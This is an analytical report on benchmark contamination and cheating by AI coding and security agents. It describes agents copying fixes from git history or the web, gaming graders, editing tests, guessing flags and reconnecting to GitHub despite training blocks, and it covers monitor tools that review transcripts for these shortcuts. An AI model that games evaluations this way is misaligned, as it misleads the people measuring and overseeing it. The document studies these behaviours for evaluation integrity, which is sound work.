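Passing a test like this is evidence of prior knowledge because a model without it has to guess the parameter's name. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model that knows later versions of Django passes 80% of the time, and one that doesn't guesses the right name 10% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favor of prior knowledge. The 10% may be too low, because the ticket contains the words "edit only". A student who built the same feature also called the parameter edit_only, according to the blog post *GSoC Task 6* (2019). If a model without prior knowledge would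 guess the name 40% of the time, the ratio is only 2.

The chain of thought is much better evidence of recall than the passing result, because a model that had made up a sensible parameter name would have no reason to write that the parameter already existed in a later release. The version number was easy to guess, since GPT-5.2 could see that it was working on a development version of Django 4.1.

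If the 31 tasks all belong to the 82 flawed ones, GPT-5.2 solved 38% of the flawed tasks. That rate seems high for luck alone, given names like get_annotation. But a strong model can sometimes infer a name from conventions in the surrounding code, and the engineers may have been too quick to call some tasks impossible. Counting all 31 as failures would lower GPT-5.2's score by 6.2 points. The true inflation could be smaller if skill explains some of the passes, or larger if prior knowledge also helped on ordinary tasks.

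Epoch AI cuts off the network and deletes all project history from after the date of the issue, so that agents can't look up the fix during the run. If a model still uses a name it wasn't given, it almost certainly learned that name in training.

### Fifteen turns of questioning

To find out whether other models could also recall the answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. It gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to get the model to reveal task details. After each reply, it could rewrite the instructions, rephrase the question, or write the opening words of the model's reply for the model to continue.

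After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had been revealed, on a scale from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 knew the answer and could give part of it away in a question, so another judge checked the strong cases for such leaks. OpenAI's staff then read the strong examples that they published.

This probe is more flexible than the truncated questions that exposed Qwen2.5 and better suited to chat models, but its results are harder to interpret. With 500 tasks, three models and 15 turns, GPT-5 had up to 22,500 chances to get a striking reply, and some fixes are only a line or two long. To judge the results, an auditor needs to know how often the same questioning would produce "strong" replies about fixes that can't have been in the model's training data.

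OpenAI also ran the probe on SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, and found fewer and milder cases, with no complete gold patch. If most of the cases on SWE-bench Verified had been good guesses, the probe should have found some on SWE-bench Pro too. But the comparison is only partial, because the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are bigger, which makes their fixes harder both to guess and to recite. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after an audit suggested that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

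### Checking the published examples

OpenAI published one example for each model. The original bug reports are public, so readers can check what each model had to remember.

**GPT-5.2.** The task concerns the Django function that checks a username and password. GPT-5 supplied the task's ID and most of its title, which is about not querying the database when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 named the function and the file, and proposed returning early `if username is None or password is None`. The wording matches the gold patch but the placement doesn't, although OpenAI describes the answer as the exact gold patch. The gold patch puts the check after a step that looks for the username under another name, such as "email". GPT-5.2 put it before that step, so its version would refuse logins from any program that passes an email address that way.

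In the bug report, *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, Augustin already suggests the same two lines. GPT-5.2 may have been recalling the report, the fix, or the current Django code, but it had not memorized the patch accurately enough to copy it.

The Claude Opus 4.5 example uses a task from Astropy, a library for astronomers that used to convert one kind of table column automatically. GPT-5 prompted Claude for the file, the function, the comment above the relevant code, and the lines beneath the comment that the pull request had changed. Claude reproduced all of them word for word. OpenAI presents this as recall of the change the pull request introduced, but the pull request only deleted those lines from the function. They were in Astropy's public code before anyone wrote the fix, so a model that had memorized the old code could have quoted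 them without seeing the pull request or the benchmark.

The issue, copied in Lightrun's *Consider removing auto-transform of structured column into NdarrayMixin*, also quotes the lines in full and proposes removing them. Every agent attempting the task gets that text, so remembering the lines gives no advantage.

The **Gemini 3 Flash** example is the best of the three, because GPT-5 gave Gemini nothing about the task except its ID. Django's rules for valid usernames accidentally allowed a line break at the end. In the bug report, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse suggested changing both ends of the pattern, to `\A` at the start and `\Z` at the end. A reviewer pointed out that the start already worked, and the final fix changed only the end. Gemini produced the final version for both of the rules that needed it, with the right file and line numbers, which it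 can't have got from the bug report alone.

However, Gemini could have got the corrected pattern from Django's released source code. The number in the task's ID is the fix's pull request number on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, so a model could connect the ID to the fix without having seen the benchmark. Gemini also didn't reproduce the task description verbatim. It shortened the title and put the final pattern where the report has Grosse's suggestion, as if it had reconstructed the description from the fix.

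All three examples are good evidence that the models had trained on material about these bugs, but weak evidence that this training raised a score, because each issue already contains the relevant lines or a working fix. Issues like these are common in the wider benchmark. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier manual check in which 32.67% of successful patches had the solution in the issue or its comments. The edit_only task is more informative about scores, because the model had information that the tests required but the issue didn't include.

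### Knowing the library or memorizing the benchmark

OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. That is very likely true, but the exposure could have happened in two ways. A model might have trained on the benchmark's own file, which lists each issue with its gold patch, or on Django's code, release notes and bug reports, as nearly every coding model does.

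A programmer who has used Django for years also knows about edit_only, and customers want a coding model to know about it too. On the benchmark, that knowledge is an unfair advantage because the task is to build a feature that doesn't exist yet. Either kind of exposure can make the score a poor predictor of how a model will handle new bugs, but only the first suggests that the developer failed to filter out a known test. Glaese told Latent Space that OpenAI normally adds canary strings to the benchmarks it publishes, but that the open-source projects behind SWE-bench contain none.

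The post also gives no count of strong cases for any model, so a reader can't tell whether Claude recalled five fixes or two hundred, or whether GPT-5.2 recalled more than Gemini. OpenAI states that models trained on the problems are more likely to succeed, but gives no scores to support this. It was also auditing two competitors' models, and it chose the models, the questions, the judges and the examples. In its favor, OpenAI began with evidence against its own model and recommended a replacement benchmark on which, as Latent Space points out, Gemini 3 was ahead of OpenAI's models.

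*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models recalled details of the tasks. Experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, starting with the ID and a few general details, and checked whether it produced specifics that weren't in the prompt. Every model tested showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The 65% includes cases in which the model only named an affected file or function, which someone who knows the library can often guess. Parts of the patch or tests are harder to guess, but the experts didn't ask the models the same questions about new bugs, so it is unclear how much of the 18% is guesswork.

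Chen and colleagues then disguised the code by renaming the project's files, classes and functions, so that Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite, without changing how the program worked. They also reworded the issues, reordered parts of the code and rewrote the lines near the bug. Scores fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points for three models on the full benchmark. A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell by 14.4 points, but on 300 tasks selected for the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming alone lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issues lowered them by at most 2.0. In one Django task, an agent needed 37 steps with the original names and 217 with the new ones, though it submitted the same patch both times.

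Unfamiliar names might make any code harder to work with, so the team repeated the experiment on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise had reduced the number of tasks GPT-5.4-mini solved by about a quarter. The control is sensible but small, since a similar drop here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The experiment also can't separate the two kinds of exposure, memorizing the benchmark and knowing Django, because the new names disguise the library in both cases.

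Newer models still reproduce public code, some much more than others. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asks agents to rebuild existing programs from a specification and measures how much of their code matches the original in runs of 12 tokens. With Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, more than half of the code matched on 24 to 30 tasks. Eight other models never reached half on any task, so common coding phrases are unlikely to explain the matches. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic excluded SWE-bench Verified tasks that showed signs of memorization from the headline score for Claude Opus 4.7.

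### Submissions identical to the gold patch

Auditors can look for copied fixes without querying any model, because teams that enter SWE-bench's public leaderboard submit their agents' patches. In November 2025 the SWE-bench team compared these patches with the gold patches. Its program removed comments, ignored any extra files the agent had changed, and counted a match only if every block of changed lines in the gold patch appeared exactly in the submission.

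On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 6.7% of a submission's patches matched the published fixes, or about 34 out of 500. Apart from one outlier, no submission exceeded 13%. Some matches are expected even without memorization, because many small bugs have one obvious fix and some issues state it. The team decided to ask for an explanation when a submission's match rate was above 20%.

The coding agent Honeycomb had an unusually high match rate of 78.7%, almost entirely because of extra patches in its file, though it looked like wholesale copying. The rate was far higher than the share of tasks the agent had solved, which made no sense because a gold patch passes its own tests. The team found that the file contained 2,236 patches, although SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks. Among the 500 patches that counted, only 16 matched, or 3.2%, which is below average. Practically all of the other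 1,736 must have matched to produce the overall figure.

The team concluded that Honeycomb's developers had probably uploaded the wrong file, one meant for the full SWE-bench that accidentally included gold patches. The developers never replied to a request for a technical report, so this is unconfirmed. It is still much more plausible than cheating, because the grader ignored the 1,736 extra patches, and someone who wanted a higher score would have put the copied answers in the 500 tasks that counted. Honeycomb's separate entry for the full benchmark also had a normal match rate of 1.7%.

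Exact matching can catch a team that submits the reference answers, but it will miss a model that reproduces a memorized fix with slight changes. *PatchBench* (2026) shows a security fix by OpenAI's Codex agent that closely resembles the human one but has a different error message and an extra comment. The SWE-bench program would remove a comment on its own line, but the error message would still prevent a match.

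## SWE-bench Pro: agents that look up the fix during the run

An agent that never saw a fix in training may still be able to find it during the test. The projects in SWE-bench use Git, which saves each change to the code as a "commit" in a hidden folder. Restoring a project's files to how they were just before the fix doesn't delete the later commits from that folder. In 2025, researchers discovered that agents could read those commits in SWE-bench's containers. In one run on pytest, a Python testing tool, Claude Sonnet 4 found that a later version had fixed the bug and decided to apply the same fix.

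The maintainers called the leak an ordinary bug. They had written code to hide the later history and wrongly believed it worked. They have since issued repaired containers. They said the leak had affected a tiny fraction of runs, based on a quick preliminary search. They also said only recent models seemed to exploit it, perhaps because of how developers had trained them.

The repair didn't cover SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI, which also built GSM1k. Deng, Da and colleagues designed it to resemble complex work at large companies (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). According to Scale Labs, its builders looked for pairs of consecutive commits in which the second fixed a bug or added a feature. The answer to a task is therefore the next commit in the project's history. The best models solved about 23% of the 731 public tasks at release and, by OpenAI's count, 80.3% eight months later.

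When the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, first ran the benchmark, it found agents copying fixes from the project history and the web. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the original setup restores the files to an earlier version but keeps all the project history.

### What Cursor's auditor found

In June 2026, Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own coding model, Composer, measured how often agents looked up the fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how an auditor model read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting and decided whether the agent had retrieved the known fix in each. The auditor saw the task description and the whole transcript, but not whether the run had passed, so it couldn't be harsher on successful runs. Cursor published no comparison of the auditor's verdicts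 with those of human readers.

The auditor counted 63% of the successful solutions as using a retrieved fix. In 57% of all runs, Opus found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's saved history for the later commit and extracted the change.

In a task from Apache Druid, a database, an agent requested a list of the files changed in the merged pull request, and GitHub's response also included the changes themselves. Another agent found a web page that displayed the benchmark's hidden tests and gold patch. A third obtained the hidden test files and wrote the exact error message the tests check for into its code.

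These transcripts are better evidence of copying than a match with the gold patch would be, because they show the agent opening the fix before it wrote its own patch.

Sometimes the agent could tell from the environment that a fix existed. One task used a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data files. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the container, but the program worked correctly because the benchmark's builders had made the container after the bug was fixed. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and searched for the fix. Deleting the project's history would not have removed this clue.

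### Use and effect

Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. If 63% of its successes used a retrieved fix, those tasks account for about 55 points of the score (0.63 × 87.1). Its score without retrieval could be well above the remaining 32%, because Opus might have solved many of those tasks without looking anything up.

Cursor checked this with a sealed rerun. It replaced each project's history with a single commit containing the starting code, then restored the original history for grading. It also blocked network access, except to approved sites for installing software packages. Opus then scored 73.0%, a drop of 14.1 points. The table converts the percentages into approximate numbers of tasks.

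| Result for Opus 4.8 | Tasks | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in the open environment | 637 | 87.1% |
| Solved using a retrieved fix | 401 | 54.9% |
| Solved without retrieving the fix | 236 | 32.2% |
| Solved in the sealed environment | 534 | 73.0% |

Opus solved about 103 fewer tasks in the sealed environment. If losing the published fixes was the only reason for the drop, Opus would have solved the other 298 of the 401 tasks without them, or about three quarters. The estimate of inflation is therefore the 14.1 points that the open environment added to the score, while the 63% is only the share of successful runs that used the fix. The sealed score of 73.0% may still overstate Opus's skill, since it may have remembered some fixes from training.

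The published percentages also leave it unclear how many runs retrieved a fix but still failed, and so did not inflate the score. If the 57% of runs that found the fix on the web and the 9% that searched the history don't overlap, Opus retrieved the fix in about 482 runs and failed 81 of them. If every run that searched the history also found the fix on the web, Opus retrieved it in about 417 runs and failed 16.

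Flawed tasks may explain the 14 points. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI used investigator agents that classed 27.4% of the tasks as broken. In 4.1% of the benchmark, the tests were too weak. The remaining 23.3% mostly had misleading descriptions or tests that required unstated details. A model that failed all of those 23.3% could score at most 76.7%. Opus scored above that limit with the fixes available and below it without them, as one would expect if the lookups supplied details missing from the task descriptions. The limit is loose because a model can sometimes guess a missing detail. Cursor also didn't publish a list of the tasks that Opus lost.

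### Other reasons for the drop

Sealing removed legitimate help as well as the answers. A programmer may need online documentation, or may read old commits to learn why the code works as it does. Cursor removed the earlier history along with the later commits. Suppose 4 of the 14 points came from losing such resources. The fixes would have been worth the other 10 points, and Opus would have solved about 82% of the retrieved tasks without them.

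The drop could also understate how much looking up fixes raised the scores. Package sites often host later releases of the same open-source projects, and those releases contain the fixes. An agent that could still reach these sites from the sealed environment might have found the answer there. Jain calls the network restriction a best-effort control.

The score of an older model, Opus 4.6, changed by less than 1 point in the same sealed environment, so sealing can't have made the tasks generally unworkable. It could still have made them harder for Opus 4.8, because newer models may make more use of documentation.

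The open and sealed scores come from separate runs, and an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples of 731 tasks gives a 95% interval of about 10 to 18 points for the drop, so chance can't plausibly explain all of it. A task-by-task comparison would be more informative, especially for the 236 tasks that Opus solved without retrieving anything. If it failed many of those in the sealed environment, the cause would have to be lost resources or ordinary variation between runs.

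Jain also reports that agents tried to look up fixes more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. The 63% therefore describes Opus under Cursor's instructions, and another evaluator with different instructions might get a quite different rate from the same model.

Cursor competes with Anthropic and has a commercial interest in the result. It recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But its own model, Composer 2.5, came out worst, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%, so more than a quarter of its original score depended on something that sealing removed. Cursor published a retrieval rate only for Opus, so it is unclear how much of Composer's drop came from copied fixes.

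An outside study also supports a drop of this size. Vaughan (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, reports that researchers at East China Normal University, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Fudan University identified four ways agents exploited SWE-bench Pro. One of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 points on the researchers' corrected version.

Cursor repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers more programming languages. The labels in brackets are effort settings.

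| Model | Open | Sealed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the open environment but 6.0 points higher with the routes closed, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two models disappeared. Composer went from 2.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 to 4.5 points behind it.

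The effect of effort is less regular. Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points at its maximum setting, 3.8 at "high" and 5.2 at "low". A more persistent agent might search longer, which would explain the larger loss at maximum, but effort alone doesn't explain why the loss was larger at "low" than at "high".

### Datacurve's audit and DeepSWE

Jain concludes that newer models exploit the tests far more often than older ones. The scores alone can't establish that, because a model's score will drop little or not at all if it copies fixes for tasks it could have solved anyway. An earlier audit suggests that Opus 4.6 may have copied such fixes.

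Datacurve, which sells training data for coding, published that audit in May 2026 when it launched its own benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model review the roughly 90 runs per model. The review found that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each copied the fix from the project's history in more than 12% of their runs. These runs made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. The rate was about 1% for Gemini models and zero for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

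In a later talk, *DeepSWE*, Datacurve engineer Shi (2026) described the 25% and 18% as how often the two models tried to recover a fix from the history. This differs from VentureBeat's version, since an attempt might fail. VentureBeat's version fits the other numbers better. Twelve percent of 90 runs is about 11, and 11 copied fixes would be a quarter of 44 passes, a believable total for Opus 4.6.

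If a quarter of Opus 4.6's passes used a copied fix, those passes account for roughly 13 points of a score in the low fifties. Yet sealing lowered its score by less than 1 point in Cursor's test. For both to be true, Opus 4.6 would have had to solve over 90% of those tasks without copying, compared with about three quarters for the stronger Opus 4.8. That seems too high. More likely, the model looked up fewer fixes under Cursor's prompt and harness, or Datacurve's 30 tasks were unrepresentative.

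With the history hidden and GitHub blocked, CAIS measured 56.7% for Opus 4.6, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. This comparison also shows no sign of a large benefit from lookups, but CAIS used a different harness from Anthropic's. When CAIS ran OpenAI's models on two harnesses, their scores differed by 4 to 25 points, easily enough to hide a real benefit from lookups.

DeepSWE avoids published fixes by using 113 new tasks, many written by maintainers of the projects involved. At launch, VentureBeat reported that each container held only the starting commit, so an agent would find no later code to copy. But three weeks later, Datacurve's own update, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), acknowledged that if a project had since added a feature similar to the one in a task, an agent could have found it in the project's history. Datacurve had criticized SWE-bench Pro for the same kind of leak.

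The flaw probably didn't inflate any scores, because the open history could only help an agent if it contained the answer. Datacurve searched the original projects for code similar to its tasks, as of 5 June, and found none. The new version deletes later commits and grades the agent's patch in a separate container. At their highest effort settings, GPT-5.5 went from 70% to 67% and Opus 4.8 from 58% to 59%. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 9.1 points, which closing a leak can't explain, but Datacurve had also removed unreliable tests and repaired outdated software in some tasks.

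Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, had found other faults by running each task's reference solution through that task's tests. All 113 solutions failed at first because Kim's machine lacked a component that the grading software needed. After Kim installed it, four still failed, even on repeated runs. Kim also searched for an existing solution to one task and found none, which supports Datacurve's claim of originality for that task but not for the other 112.

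### Private code with an open history

An agent can also look up a fix in private code if the evaluator leaves it accessible. Superconductor, which sells a workspace for coding agents, built a benchmark from ten pull requests in its own codebase. In *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, Rajendhran reports an audit of 339 runs. The agents used Git in every run, mostly for ordinary purposes, so an auditor who treated any look at the history as cheating would have flagged all 339. The agents retrieved the real solution in 49 runs, reusing it directly in 32 and relying on it while writing their own version in 17.

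Grok 4.5 accounted for 20 of the 49 cases, in only 30 runs. Superconductor then deleted only the later commits, blocked GitHub and reran the benchmark. Grok 4.5 at its highest effort setting, running in Cursor, fell from first place to eighth. Only two agents in the new runs tried to fetch the missing history. The ranking is imprecise because there were only ten tasks, but the transcripts show where the solutions came from. The tasks came from a company's internal work, so the agents are unlikely to have remembered the solutions from public code.

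### Who is responsible

Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro from public fixes, and its original setup left the later commits in place, where agents could find those fixes. Evaluators who left internet access on gave agents another way to find them. These look like ordinary mistakes, since SWE-bench's maintainers and Datacurve had both made similar ones while trying to keep agents from finding the fixes. The transcripts contain no evidence that Anthropic arranged for Opus to have the fixes.

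The developer may still be responsible for the agent's tendency to look up fixes. If reinforcement learning rewards a copied fix as much as an original solution, it will encourage copying whenever that is easier. Alibaba saw signs of this while training Qwen3-Coder-Next. Its team had removed the usual links to later code, but as training went on, agents tried to reconnect their copies of the projects to GitHub or download the history again, so the team had to add another block. Cursor's study includes no comparable evidence about how Anthropic trained Opus.

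Whether the agent broke a rule depends on its instructions. A programmer on the job who finds that someone has already fixed a bug should normally use that fix. An agent told only to resolve the issue might reasonably do the same, and its transcript would look identical to that of an agent that knew the lookup was forbidden.

Some evidence suggests that explicit rules change what agents do. VentureBeat reports that SWE-bench Pro's prompt included an instruction not to modify the tests. Opus 4.7 wrote and ran new tests in 28% of its SWE-bench Pro runs, compared with over 80% on DeepSWE, which had no such instruction. GPT-5.4 showed a similar difference, though the two benchmarks also had different tasks. An evaluator could test whether a rule affects lookups by leaving the routes to the published fix open and adding a sentence to the prompt that forbids agents from using it. If the lookups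 stopped, the earlier ones probably happened because nobody had forbidden them. If they continued, there would be much stronger evidence that the model was knowingly breaking the rules.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that Anthropic documented a related behaviour when it ran Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research. In some runs, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking, then searched for the encoded answers and tried to decode them. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. This is harder to excuse as normal programming than checking GitHub for an existing fix, which a programmer could do without suspecting a test.

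A company that publishes a score should explain how it got it. After the sealed rerun, Cursor stopped treating Composer's ordinary SWE-bench Pro score as reliable, according to Jain. Other evaluators may still be using a setup that lets agents look up the fix. CAIS released repaired containers but warns that the official ones in Harbor, the testing software it used, may still be open to the same exploits.

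## Cybench, CVE-Bench and AutoLab: reading transcripts for how a score was earned

Cursor's 63% figure for Opus 4.8 depended on another model to read 731 transcripts. Few evaluators could read that many by hand. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, generates thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. Evaluators therefore use language models to search them for shortcuts. Anyone who relies on such a search needs to know what the reviewing model looked for and how often it is wrong.

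### From a saved log to a finding

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a review tool that CAISI built that year and ran on transcripts it had already collected for other purposes. A reviewer model receives the transcript, the original grade, the intended solution (such as the gold patch for a SWE-bench task), and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. The reviewer names any kinds of cheating it found, rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and lists the messages that support the finding. Three different models review each transcript, and CAISI reported cases where their average confidence was at least 5.

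CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI first had its reviewers flag too much, such as every internet search, so that staff could read the flagged transcripts and tighten the rules. When reviewers disagreed about a transcript, a rule was often unclear. The reviewers had trouble telling whether an agent had passed, so CAISI gave them the grade. On hacking tasks, they mistook ordinary solutions for cheating until CAISI showed them the intended solutions.

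People then checked every successful case of cheating that CAISI reported. This protects against false alarms, but nobody read all the transcripts the tool did not flag, so the counts may be too low.

### Retrieved answers and gamed graders

CAISI found agents both retrieving solutions and gaming graders. They retrieved solutions on Cybench, for example, whose 40 tasks come from hacking competitions where a competitor breaks into a system to find a secret string called a flag. Many competitors later published walkthroughs, and some agents found one online and submitted the flag from it.

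CVE-Bench shows how an agent can game a grader. The agent has to exploit a particular software vulnerability, but the grader checks only for an effect on the server, such as whether it has stopped responding. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially written request that would put the server in an endless loop. It flooded the server with data instead, and the grader counted this as a success.

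| Benchmark | What the agent did | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 tasks) | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Read a later version of the code containing the fix | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Passed the tests without properly fixing the bug | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench (15 tasks) | Caused the effect without using the vulnerability | Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o; no total given |

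Retrieval is usually easier to recognize in a transcript than grader gaming, because the agent opens a page and the answer appears in its next message. Grader gaming may involve only ordinary commands, so the reviewer has to understand what the task was meant to test. On CVE-Bench, several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests those tasks were badly built.

Attempts to cheat failed much more often than they succeeded. All 14 models in CAISI's chart of flag guessing tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and some did so in a majority of tasks or runs, but none guessed correctly. On CVE-Bench, some agents edited their own copy of the target's code, which had no effect on the real server. On SWE-bench Verified, some changed the tests, which the grader restores before scoring. None of these attempts inflated a score. Whether guessing a flag counts as cheating is also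 debatable, so a count of attempts depends heavily on what the auditor includes.

The successful agents may not have broken any rule they were given. CAISI's Cybench prompt didn't forbid looking up flags or walkthroughs, and its CVE-Bench prompt didn't require agents to use the vulnerability. CAISI has since added both rules. The clearer prompts also reduced false alarms from the review tool.

A later audit of Cybench found far more cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, describes how the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty tasks. Under an ordinary prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Kouremetis contrasts this with the NIST review, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs, but the 37.1% is a share of passes and the 0.3% is a share of all runs. Dreadnode's agents passed 41.5% of the time on average, and 26.1% of the time without cheating, so about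 15% of all runs passed by cheating, which is still around 50 times the NIST rate. Newer models and a different selection of tasks could explain much of the difference, and CAISI's tool may have missed some cases. Cheating inflated the average score by at most about 15 percentage points, because some of the agents that cheated might have found the flag honestly.

Dreadnode also tested whether instructions would stop the cheating. One prompt told agents to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search the internet for the solution. A stricter one listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The full version of *Every Model Cheats* (2026) covers 1,518 transcripts, one for each combination of model, task and prompt. Cheating fell from 33.0% under the ordinary prompt to 8.5% under the strictest, so explicit rules prevented most of it. But eight models still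 passed some tasks by cheating. Their transcripts are much better evidence of rule-breaking than CAISI's, because the prompt explicitly forbade cheating.

### HackDetect and the sorting network

Even a confirmed shortcut doesn't always inflate a score. HackDetect, which Shao and colleagues developed at Tencent, normally flags a score as misleading only when there is evidence that the test made a shortcut available, the agent used it, and the grader rewarded the result. The exception is a broken grader. In one WildClawBench task, an agent read a book chapter and stopped without writing the requested summary, and its empty submission received full marks.

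The method starts from the task description, the transcript, the submitted files and the grader's output. A filter flags events that might matter, such as the reading of a private file, and is designed to flag too many. A judge model, usually GPT-5.5, then examines one event at a time. It can open more of the saved record but can't run commands or change the score. It must cite the exact messages and lines behind each conclusion, and a further check rejects citations to messages or lines that don't exist.

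One of the 36 research and engineering tasks in AutoLab, for example, is to find a sorting network for 16 numbers that uses as few comparisons as possible. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts any set of numbers of a given size in order. Each comparison checks two positions and swaps their numbers if they are in the wrong order. Sorting three numbers takes three comparisons: positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. The task is meant to test how well the agent can search for a network.

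| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Was a shortcut available? | The task's metadata identifies a known network with 60 comparisons, which is also published elsewhere |
| Did the agent use it? | It submitted that network, and the transcript contains no search for one |
| Did the grader reward it? | It gave the full reward of 1.0 |

HackDetect therefore calls the score misleading. That is reasonable if the task is meant to measure search, but the evidence doesn't show where the agent got the network. It may have remembered the published design from training. In that case, contamination inflated the score, and blocking access to files or websites during the test would not have helped. The size of the inflation is also unknown, because nobody reran the task with a similar unpublished problem.

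### What 2,385 transcripts contained

Shao and colleagues applied the method to 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks and reported 431 positive findings, or 18%. The table gives some of the results.

| Benchmark | Transcripts | Positive findings |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 331 (67.0%) |
| AutoLab | 36 | 24 (66.7%) |
| SWE-bench Verified, suspicious runs only | 106 | 23 (21.7%) |
| SWE-bench Pro, suspicious runs only | 130 | 14 (10.8%) |
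| DeepSWE | 111 | 5 (4.5%) |
| MLS-Bench Lite | 139 | 0 |
| Tencent's internal benchmarks, combined | 981 | 3 (0.3%) |

These rates can't be compared directly. For five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, the team audited only runs that already looked suspicious. The Frontier Science figure covers only the 494 passing runs out of 960 attempts, so HackDetect judged about 34% of all attempts to have passed with a misleading score. On that OpenAI benchmark of scientific research problems, agents often found the paper behind a problem and copied its solution. HackDetect found almost no misleading scores on Tencent's own benchmarks. This may be because private tasks have fewer published answers to copy, but Tencent was also auditing its own tests.

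The AutoLab figure is weaker evidence than the others. The paper's abstract describes it as evidence of exposure and reward hacking in two-thirds of tasks, but an appendix shows that the 24 tasks are those where a shortcut was available, whether or not the agent took it. In one, the agent could have read the expected results of a database operation from a file, but it wrote a genuine solution and never opened the file. In another, the inputs were fixed, so the agent could have prepared its answers in advance, but it also did that task properly. The paper doesn't report how many of the 24 scores were misleading. Its separate tally of 352 misleading scores equals the positive findings from five other benchmarks, so it appears to leave AutoLab out.

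Some findings also depend on a debatable view of what the task should measure. In a Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to write a program that fights other programs in a simulated computer. The test ran 100 rounds against one opponent and let the program keep some memory between rounds. The agent's program tried two strategies in the early rounds and then kept the better one. HackDetect calls this a loophole because the task was supposed to test the design of a single strong program, but a human player who knew the rules might well do the same and consider it good strategy.

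### What the measured gaps leave out

Shao and colleagues had scores both with and without the shortcut for only five cases. The gaps were large, ranging from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they are weak evidence of the average inflation on any benchmark.

The gap of 1.00 came from the empty book summary, where the agent didn't exploit anything. Two other gaps, 0.835 and 0.859, came from cases that the developers of another benchmark, EdgeBench, found while building it. The gap of 0.621 came from a test the team built to demonstrate a weakness. The task was to work out which variables in a dataset cause which others, but the data listed causes before effects. A program that relied on this order scored 0.639, while one that didn't scored 0.018.

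The remaining gap, 0.447 on Frontier Science, is the most relevant to ordinary use. It is the average score of runs whose answers closely matched the source paper (0.850) minus the average of the other runs (0.403). The study describes this gap as the effect of removing access to the answer. But runs that failed to find or use the source paper may have scored lower for other reasons too, so the comparison is weaker evidence than Cursor's sealed reruns.

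### How often the judges are right

HackDetect's developers compared its judge with human labels on 53 Frontier Science transcripts. People had labelled 38 answers as copied from the source, 12 as genuine and 3 as recalled from memory. The judge caught 29 of the 38 copied answers and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine ones, so 94% of its flags were correct. It also agreed with the human labels on all 21 sampled MLS-Bench transcripts, including some where an agent had read a hidden file without using it.

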